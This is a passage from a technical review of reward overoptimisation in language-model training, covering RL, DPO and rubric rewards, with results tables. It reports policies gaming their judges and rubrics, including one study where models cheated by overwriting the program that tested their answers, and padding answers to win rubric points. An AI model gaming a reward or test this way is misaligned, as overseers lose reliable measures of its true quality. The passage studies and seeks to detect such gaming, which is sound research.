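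The variance of the rewards depends on the policy as well as on the reward model, so no reward model is best for every policy. A judge that easily separates a weak model's answers might give almost all of a stronger model's answers an 8 out of 10. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can restore the spread of scores that were uniformly compressed but can't separate answers with identical scores.

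Some errors can even speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) divides reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. For example, scoring a mediocre answer too low can keep the policy from getting stuck on it and help the policy learn to produce better ones. An accuracy test counts this error the same as one that rewards a bad answer.

### What SFT does with a teacher's errors

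SFT has no comparable way to amplify a rare error. Its average loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the teacher does. If the teacher blames the Earth's shadow for the Moon's phases in 1% of its answers, a model that imitates it well will do so in about 1% of its own. In the graded example, reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.5$ raised the frequency of an error from 1% of answers to 87%.

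Supervised fine-tuning can also pass on errors. If the teacher always makes a particular mistake, a model that imitates it well will too, and a weaker model may add mistakes of its own. But the damage is easier to predict than in reinforcement learning, because the frequency of errors in the training data is a reasonable guide to their frequency in the trained model, whereas the frequency of a judge's errors before reinforcement learning is not.

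SFT loses part of this advantage when a judge selects the answers. Suppose researchers sample several answers per prompt from the checkpoint in the graded example and keep only the one that the faulty judge scores highest. The overrated answers would make up about 4% of the SFT data with four samples per prompt and 47% with 64. Selection can multiply the share of a rare error by at most the number of samples, whereas the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ grows without limit as $\beta$ falls.

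Later reinforcement learning can also amplify errors that a model copied during SFT. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Khalifa and colleagues (2026) in which models could cheat on number puzzles by overwriting the program that tested their answers. The researchers first fine-tuned six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without this fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their true performance only levelled off.

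## How quality changes as training against a judge continues

The formula for the optimal policy describes where training leads, but a developer can stop at any earlier point. If quality rises and then falls, the final policy may be worse than an earlier checkpoint but still better than the starting one, and stopping sooner would solve much of the problem. If quality never rises, no later checkpoint will be better than the starting one. The term "overoptimisation" applies whenever the reward rises while true quality falls, whether the policy has become worse than its starting checkpoint or only worse than it was at its peak.

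### Curves for a learned reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first detailed measurements. Human judgements of every checkpoint would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They took GPT-3 policies that had already been through SFT on human-written answers, optimised them against the smaller models, and tracked the reference model's score.

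The reference model in this experiment both produced the labels and defined quality, so the labels were correct by definition. Any decline in quality must therefore come from what the small reward models failed to learn, not from errors in the labels.

Gao and colleagues optimised the policies with PPO, usually without a KL penalty, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With both methods, the reference score first rose and then fell as the answers moved away from those of the starting checkpoint. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from that checkpoint, these curves fit the reference score well:

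$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The starting checkpoint has a score of 0, and one unit is a standard deviation of the reference scores. The coefficient $a$ sets how quickly quality improves early on, and $b$ sets how strongly the improvement fades and then reverses. The RL curve has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right at the very start of training.

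Gao and colleagues relate the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Some of the reward model's error is like random noise, so optimisation partly selects answers whose scores the noise happens to raise. If the noise is independent of true quality, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of any rise in the reward reflects better quality. This lowers $a$, but it can't make quality fall. The fall in quality, and so most of $b$, probably comes from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while in RL $a$ hardly depended on their size.

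Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero, and at the distance where the curve returns to zero, the policy has lost everything it gained.

| Method | Distance $d$ at the peak | Gain at the peak | Distance $d$ at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | $a/2b$ | $a^2/4b$ | $a/b$ |
| RL | $e^{a/b-1}$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

On these curves, a policy has to go well past its peak before it becomes worse than its starting checkpoint. Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.2 in an RL run. The score peaks at 0.90 when the KL divergence is 20, and returns to zero only when the divergence reaches 148. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in Gao and colleagues' runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At that rate, a run would lose its whole gain after about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak.

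Best-of-$n$ is safer still, because its KL divergence is only $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain peaks at about 147 samples and would disappear at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000.

One prompt from the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a small reward model chose "A sponge", which the reference model scored at 0.48. From 100 samples, it chose a sentence about tornadoes. The small model gave this sentence a much higher reward, but the reference model scored it at −0.34. That was still better than the first sample, a confused answer about mussels that scored −0.52. Results for a single prompt are noisy, and the reference score for this one recovered to 0.55 when the small model chose from 30,000 samples.

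Gao and colleagues' main finding is therefore that quality peaks and then falls. Their formulas imply that it would fall below the starting checkpoint in a long enough run. Policy size made little difference to when quality peaked. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, because the policy stopped sooner on the same curve and did not reach a higher peak. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

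The height of the peak also depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified setting in which the true rewards of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting checkpoint can't raise the limit. More comparisons raise it very slowly. With $p = 0.1$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.1 to 4.7 standard deviations.

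Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak score closely followed the square root of $\log M$, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. They used best-of-$n$ sampling and reweighted sampled answers to approximate the optimal policy, but they did not train a policy, so the result supports the formula for RL only indirectly.

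### The same rise and fall in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but its results can follow the same course. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, each with seven values of the KL weight $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

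The win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. Gao and colleagues' RL curve fitted these win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$, so the exact shape is uncertain. When $\beta$ allowed a large divergence, most of the 6.9B models performed best after training on a quarter of the data and got worse before the first pass was complete. The 1B models began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9B model trained with IPO, a loss that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers, hardly declined.

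As with likelihood displacement, the cause may be that the DPO loss doesn't directly limit answers outside the pairs. Even policies with the lowest possible loss can differ widely. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers that are equally likely at the start, and the data contain one comparison in which the first answer beats the second and another with the opposite result. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives these two answers equally often, whether it gives each half the time or gives each 0.5% of the time and the third answer 99% of the time.

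The lower win rates show that the policies ended below their peak. These rates were measured against human summaries, so the fall alone doesn't show whether any policy also ended below its SFT checkpoint.

### Training small models against language-model judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tests more directly whether an AI judge can leave a policy worse than it started. Using GSM8K arithmetic problems, Wang fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B and 1.5B parameters on 2,000 worked solutions, then trained them further with GRPO and no KL penalty. The judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and assessed whether the final answer was right. The reward was the judge's estimated probability of "Yes", which Wang had calibrated on answers from the starting checkpoints.

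Seven of the judges were at least as large as the policies they trained, and an eighth, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its 1.5B policy. The table shows accuracy on 200 held-out problems, averaged over two to four runs. The last column gives the share of held-out answers that the judge accepted at the start and after 150 steps.

| Policy | Source of the reward | Accuracy at the start | Best change during training | Accuracy after 150 steps | Answers accepted |
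|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.33 | −0.038 | 0.02 | 62% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.33 | +0.015 | 0.09 | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.33 | −0.021 | 0.11 | 60% → 91% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.33 | −0.018 | 0.21 | 59% → 94% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.33 | 0.000 | 0.25 | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | +0.032 | 0.30 | 60% → 88% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.33 | +0.026 | 0.33 | 47% → 58% |
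| 0.5B | Correct answers | 0.33 | +0.048 | 0.32 | – |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.61 | +0.037 | 0.43 | 78% → 99% |
| 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | −0.005 | 0.44 | 65% → 93% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.61 | +0.003 | 0.47 | not recorded |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 | +0.030 | 0.59 | 69% → 90% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 | +0.034 | 0.61 | 66% → 78% |
| 1.5B | Correct answers | 0.61 | +0.055 | 0.65 | – |

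In eight of the 12 combinations of policy and judge, the policy ended at least 0.08 below its starting checkpoint, and in the other four it ended about where it started. No combination gained more than 0.04 at any point, which is little more than the standard error, so quality hardly rose before it declined. One likely reason is that the judges were easy to fool from the start. At a threshold that accepted 80% of correct answers, they also accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong ones.

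The runs that used correct answers as the reward help separate the judge's effect from that of the training recipe. In a larger test on 500 problems, this reward raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so that policy's lack of progress under the judges can be attributed to them. The 0.5B policy gained only 0.022, which could be due to chance, so its failure to improve may have had little to do with the judges. The judges more likely caused its collapse to 0.02 or 0.09, since nothing similar happened with correct answers as the reward.

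The wrong answers that judges accepted mostly contained ordinary mistakes, rather than nonsense or phrases that trick the judge. In one, the 1.5B policy correctly found that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these to get 31 instead of 41. The Qwen 7B judge gave it a reward of 0.82. In a sample of 220 accepted answers marked as wrong, 127 had set up the problem wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 had misread a quantity. With most judges, accepted wrong answers were shorter than rejected ones.

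### Rising accuracy on sampled answers

The policies' training answers looked more favourable. In 11 of the 12 combinations, their accuracy rose early in training before falling again. For example, under the Qwen 7B judge, the 0.5B policy's accuracy on training answers rose from 0.23 to 0.47, although its held-out accuracy stayed near 0.33.

The two measurements generate answers differently. During training, the policy samples each token at random according to its probabilities. In the held-out test, it uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. As a simplified example, suppose a policy gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Most of its samples are wrong, even though its most likely answer is correct. If training raises the probability of the correct answer to 80%, accuracy on samples doubles while the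 most likely answer stays the same. Wang calls this change sharpening.

To check this explanation, Wang tested checkpoints from step 50 with both random sampling and greedy decoding. Under the Qwen 3B judge, the 0.5B policy's accuracy rose by 0.13 with random sampling but by only 0.004 with greedy decoding. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 0.23 with sampling and 0.035 with greedy decoding. Most of the improvement came on problems that greedy decoding already solved, where sampled accuracy rose from 0.33 to 0.67 for the 0.5B policy and from 0.49 to 0.79 for the 1.5B policy. The data can't rule out a small real gain. Wang's measurements of the starting checkpoints were also 0.02 to 0.03 lower than in the main runs, for unclear reasons.

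Sharpening also occurred at step 50 when the policy was rewarded for correct answers, so it isn't a sign that a policy is exploiting its judge. Sharpening helps someone who samples answers at random, but greedy decoding offers a similar benefit without training. The starting 0.5B policy solved 15% of the held-out problems with random sampling and 31% with greedy decoding.

A stronger judge can produce a clear improvement. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on harder mathematics problems with a judge that their company, FuturixAI, built from a 27B Qwen model. The judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct without seeing the reference answer. They presented the two options in both orders, as Lee and colleagues had done with pairs of answers, and calibrated the estimates on 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

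After 100 steps of training against the judge, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the reference answers reached 76.9%, while random rewards raised accuracy by a statistically insignificant 0.65 points. The gap between the judge's scores and true correctness stayed stable, so the policy had apparently not begun to exploit the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured accuracy on random samples, though at a lower temperature than in training, so some of the gain may come from the policy giving the answers it already favored more often.

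Calibration alone can't explain why this run went better than Wang's, because Wang calibrated the judges too. Agnihotri and Kapoor also used a much larger judge, a small KL penalty and a shorter run. Their judge was less reliable on hard problems. When they trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge estimated an average 28% chance that an answer was correct, but 17% were. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by only 1.9 points in that run.

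### The judge's accuracy or its lead over the policy

Researchers disagree about what determines how quickly and how far a policy exploits its judge. One explanation, which Wang attributes to Kenton and colleagues, is the gap in capability between the two. On this view, exploitation is worst when the judge is weaker than the policy, so even a good judge would need replacing as the policy improved. Another explanation is that the judge's accuracy matters most, and a weak policy can exploit a poor judge just as a strong one can. Kenton and colleagues found that policies exploited a weaker judge sooner, but this fits both explanations, because a weaker judge is less accurate and also less capable relative to the policy.

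Wang tried to separate them by training two policies against several of the same judges. Wang measured each judge's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and defined the capability gap as the log odds of the AUC minus the log odds of the policy's starting accuracy. Wang measured exploitation with a "fooled fraction", which is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than at the start and 1 if it accepts all of them.

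Wang chose two comparisons in advance. In each, the 0.5B policy was trained against a less accurate judge than the 1.5B policy was, but the judge's lead over the policy was larger for the 0.5B policy.

| Comparison | Policy and judge | Capability gap | Judge's AUC | Steps until the fooled fraction reached 0.3 | Fooled fraction in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B, Qwen 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
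| First | 1.5B, Qwen 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5B, Qwen 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5B, Qwen 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the policy with the larger gap fooled its judge sooner and eventually more thoroughly. If the gap determined how long this took, that policy should have taken at least as long as the other. The results don't merely reflect which problems were left unsolved as the policies changed, because the fooled fractions were much the same as the overall ones on 324 problems that both policies had always got wrong at the start.

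Across all 12 combinations, the final fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the capability gap. Only the first is clearly different from zero, but the difference between the two correlations is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.95 to 0.00. For speed, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The combinations also share judges and policies, so they provide less information than 12 independent ones would.

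The two explanations are hard to separate partly because the judge's AUC depends on which policy's answers it judges. The Qwen 3B judge had an AUC of 0.844 on the 0.5B policy's answers but 0.808 on the 1.5B policy's, presumably because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot.

More importantly, Wang's experiment barely tests the capability-gap explanation, which is mainly about policies that are clearly more capable than their judges. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than the policy it trained, and it solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, about the same as the policy's 61%. The policy fooled it about as quickly as it fooled the Qwen 1.5B judge, so the comparison gives no evidence that the gap matters. But the comparison could have missed an effect, because both fooled fractions ended above 0.96, leaving little room for a difference, and the judges came from different model generations.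 A policy that clearly overtakes its judge, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, might still behave differently. Wang's experiment also used only small models and one task, and the judges wrote no reasoning before their verdicts.

A judge's size is a poor substitute for its accuracy when choosing a judge. Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less often, but judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. However, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that accuracy before training predicted exploitation poorly, and that policies exploited the more accurate of two related judges more often. Wang's judges were general models not specially trained to judge, and the link with AUC may hold only for such models.

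### Locating the peak without correct answers

A developer who could measure true quality throughout training would keep the best checkpoint. The judge's score can't replace that measurement because it usually keeps rising, even when true quality falls. In Kenton and colleagues' ordinary RLAIF runs, for example, the reward increased while accuracy fell.

The training loss is not a much better guide to overoptimisation. *EvalStop* (2026) tested a rule that stops a run when its loss levels off. The rule stopped only 38.3% of the overoptimised runs and also 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at a similar point in both. Stopping at a fixed point in training interrupted 64.5% of healthy runs. A rule based on an outside evaluation interrupted only 1.5% of them, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were overoptimised. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found little relation between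 a checkpoint's loss and its win rate, or between its win rate and how accurately it ranked the preference pairs.

The right limit on KL divergence varies. PPO moved much further from the starting checkpoint than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other. Gao and colleagues' formulas locate the peak once $a$ and $b$ are known, but estimating these coefficients requires reference scores that a developer lacks. Aouad and colleagues suggest a limit that grows with $\log(pM)$. A developer can easily count the number of comparisons, $M$, but can't readily observe $p$.

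Accuracy can keep rising after a policy has clearly begun to exploit its judge. Wang found that in 33 of 42 runs, the fooled fraction passed 0.3 before the policy's sampled answers peaked in accuracy. A policy can learn to fool its judge on some problems while still improving on others, so stopping at the first sign of exploitation may give up useful training.

A reference judge from another model family can detect some of the exploitation. Wang had Llama 3.2 3B score wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the 1.5B judge produced fooled fractions of only 0.05 and −0.18, so most of them did not fool the Llama model. Answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges produced fractions between 0.07 and 0.36. A second judge may therefore be least useful when the first is already fairly good. Liu and colleagues' policies also fooled their reference judge.

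Another approach is to detect unusual answers rather than get a second opinion. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes using a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B. The resulting policy did better than one trained with a KL penalty. But GPT-4 was the evaluator, so this result depends on GPT-4 recognising reward hacking.

Where the task allows it, the most dependable check is a set of held-out problems with known answers, but the set has to be large. With 200 problems, an accuracy of 61% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, roughly the size of the largest gain from any of Wang's judges. Reducing the error to one point would take about 2,400 problems. Wang also evaluated each run 20 to 25 times in roughly the first 150 steps, so a checkpoint could easily be selected because it scored well by chance.

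## When the written grading criteria leave something out

A judge can mark every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric omits what makes the answer bad. An answer to the earlier Moon prompt could meet every criterion, then falsely claim that the Moon does not rotate and add six paragraphs about tides. It would earn 12 points out of 12, and a more accurate judge would give it the same score.

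Training on an incomplete rubric can still improve a policy, at least for a while. Let $q$ be an answer's true quality and $r$ its rubric score. For the best policy under the KL-penalised objective,

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(q, r)$$

where the average and the covariance are over the policy's own answers. Weakening the penalty therefore helps only while higher-scoring answers also tend to be better. Suppose a checkpoint gives short answers 70% of the time, medium ones 25% and long ones 5%. Their rubric scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, all correctly marked, but their true qualities are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 because the long answers are full of padding. Average quality starts at 0.55, rises to 0.57 at $\beta = 0.2$, and falls to 0.43 at $\beta = 0.05$, when 92% of the answers are long.

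### Separating the judge's errors from the rubric's

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish incomplete rubrics from faulty judging. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, running each subject once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, the training judge and a panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. A criterion counted towards the reference score only if all three panel members agreed that the answer met it.

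On the starting model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and its false positives made up 10.3% and 19.8% of all criteria. Its false positive rate is higher when measured only on the criteria that the answers failed. The starting model's reference scores suggest that its answers failed roughly 75% of the medical criteria and 70% of the science ones, so the weak judge accepted about 14% and 28% of these failed criteria.

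To track such errors during training, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. They consider only newly credited criteria, which the training judge marks as met at one checkpoint but did not mark as met at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by rubric weight, that all three panel members reject.

| Run | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|
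| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can rise even if the judge doesn't make more errors. If false credits stay at 40 points per interval while genuine ones fall from 60 to 20, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. Either way, the policy is learning less of value. In the medical run with the weak judge, the judge's score kept rising, while the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters had higher reference scores, but their exploitation rates rose by about as much.

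The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error were much the same. Both judges often accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, or that touched on the right topic without making the required claim. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes similar errors in training Qwen3-8B on HealthBench. The training reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell, even when the training judge was the fairly recent GPT-5.4-mini.

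Mahmoud and colleagues' two medical policies also scored differently on HealthBench, whose criteria played no part in training. The starting model scored 0.214, and both policies finished well above it. The weak-judge policy peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper puts the loss at a quarter, but its scores imply 19%.) The strong-judge policy barely declined, from a peak of 0.319 to 0.316.

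### Better with the rubric, worse without it

The panel's preference reversed when it judged the answers without a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final strong-judge medical policy with its starting model, an ordinary instruction-tuned release, on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. The second verdict means that training made the policy worse than the model it started from.

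The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without the rubric. The table gives the average ratings on the medical test prompts and on HealthBench, before and after training.

| Quality | Medical prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
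| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The policy's overall rating on HealthBench fell even though its HealthBench score rose by almost half. This supports the earlier caution about the HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

A stronger judge reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. The science policy trained with the strong judge came closest to matching its starting model, but won only 37.6% of comparisons with it.

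This is probably because rubrics mostly list things to include. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to the absence of errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

Training raised the share of presence criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can satisfy with a stock sentence, gained the most, rising from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific factual claims carried half the total weight but rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims increased. When a policy met more presence criteria on a given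 prompt, it also tended to make more false claims, but the proportion of its claims that were false hardly changed. The longer answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims.

This evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run. The evaluators' instructions may also have exaggerated the decline. Under them, the panel had to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and padding directly lowered scores on two of the five qualities, conciseness and relevance.

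*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such instructions can matter. One policy trained with a modified rubric reward won 20.7% of comparisons with its starting model under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, and 88.6% under a different set. The second test did not include a policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward, so it is unclear whether different instructions would also reverse Mahmoud and colleagues' result.

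### Changing the reward, and a comparison with SFT

Ryu and colleagues tested for causation by changing the reward. They used the same starting model and medical data as Mahmoud and colleagues but a different judge, and GPT-5.4 evaluated the results. With the ordinary rubric reward, answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and the policy won only 3.1% of comparisons with its starting model. The share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%.

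Adding the missing criteria in general terms barely helped. When every rubric also required the answer to be necessary throughout and factually correct, the policy won 4.3% of comparisons. Giving more weight to the existing absence criteria raised this to 8.5%. One likely reason the added criteria had little effect is that a medical rubric has about 30 criteria, so two more change the total only slightly. A strict criterion that all the sampled answers fail also gives GRPO no training signal. A reward that checked each sentence for necessity and correctness, and combined the result with the rubric score, raised the win rate to 68.0%. This supports the view that the omissions caused the decline, although the evaluator judged much the same qualities as the new reward.

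*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a different cause: rubric rewards add up separate criteria, so a policy that misses the most important decision can make up the lost points with easy extras. In one example, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The policy answered with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one that a referral should not be buried in a long text.

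The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each question's own criteria. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria test whether the answer gets the key decision right for the user. Each trained model's score in the table is an average over three runs.

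| Reward used to train Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

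Grouping the criteria or scoring them together, without changing their wording, recovered roughly a third of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers recovered almost none, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Even with grouping or joint scoring, about two-thirds of the loss remained, and omissions from the criteria could still explain much of it. The two explanations also work together, since padding raises the score only if some criteria reward it and none penalises it enough.

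Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that a quality can decline even when the rubric includes it. As their chat policy's total rubric score rose, its score on the conciseness criteria fell steadily, because other criteria carried more weight. The policy's Arena-Hard score peaked at 70.8 and averaged 67.4 late in training, still above the starting model's 61.8.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also compares rubric-based reinforcement learning with SFT, which Mahmoud and colleagues do not do. SFT did better on both medical measures. Training on RubricHub's published answers, each the highest-scoring of six samples, raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 26.0. Coverage was 35.1 with SFT and 31.9 with reinforcement learning, on a slightly different set of questions.

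Both methods used rubric scores, but choosing the best of six answers, as SFT did, amplifies a flaw in the rubric far less than reinforcement learning can. The same is true of a faulty judge. However, SFT lowered the 4B model's score on GPQA Diamond by 5.1 points, while reinforcement learning on science rubrics raised it by 3.6. Over seven benchmarks in four subjects, the two methods averaged almost the same, 45.0 for SFT and 45.6 for reinforcement learning.

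The decline was also not universal. Two evaluators who saw no rubric compared the rubric-trained policies with their starting model. The table shows how often each evaluator preferred the starting model, excluding ties and pairs where its verdict changed with the order of the answers.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
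| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both evaluators found that training had made the medical answers worse and improved the writing. They disagreed almost completely about science. The evidence that quality fell below that of the starting checkpoint is therefore much stronger in medicine than in the other subjects.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a way to decide when to stop without paying for a panel. Their measure, the self-internalisation gap, compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its instructions. At each checkpoint, the policy sees the rubric and writes ten answers to each test prompt. The gap is the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers without the rubric, minus the average with it:

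$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right]$$

Here $C$ is the rubric and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If the averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy has learned to write without the rubric much as it does when the rubric is in its prompt.

In all four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference score and peaked within 100 steps of it. Under the weak judges, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while going by the judges' own scores would have meant training to the end. But the practical benefit of using the gap was small. For the three sizes of medical policy trained with the weak judge, checkpoints chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13% below the best reference score, and those chosen by the judge's score were 0.45%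 to 1.81% below it.

The gap also can't reflect what the rubric leaves out, because it measures progress towards answers written to satisfy that rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet the panel preferred the starting model to the trained one when judging without the rubric.

These tests also showed that the starting model could already earn a reference score of 0.75 when it saw the medical rubric. The policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the rubric.

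### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues blame some of the decline on rewarding the same criteria at every step. Many rubrics contain generic items such as "well-organized", and a policy that learns an easy way to satisfy one can use it on every prompt. Late in the science training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the length limit.

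One remedy is to remove a random share of each prompt's criteria from the reward at every training step, always keeping at least three. All the sampled answers to a prompt lose the same criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This requires no extra calls to the judge.

Dropout is meant to make narrow advantages unreliable. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_k$ the answer's mark on it minus the group's average mark. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability $f$, the answer's expected lead over the group shrinks by the factor $1-f$, which GRPO's rescaling largely undoes. The variance of the lead is

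$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and 1.6 for the second. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

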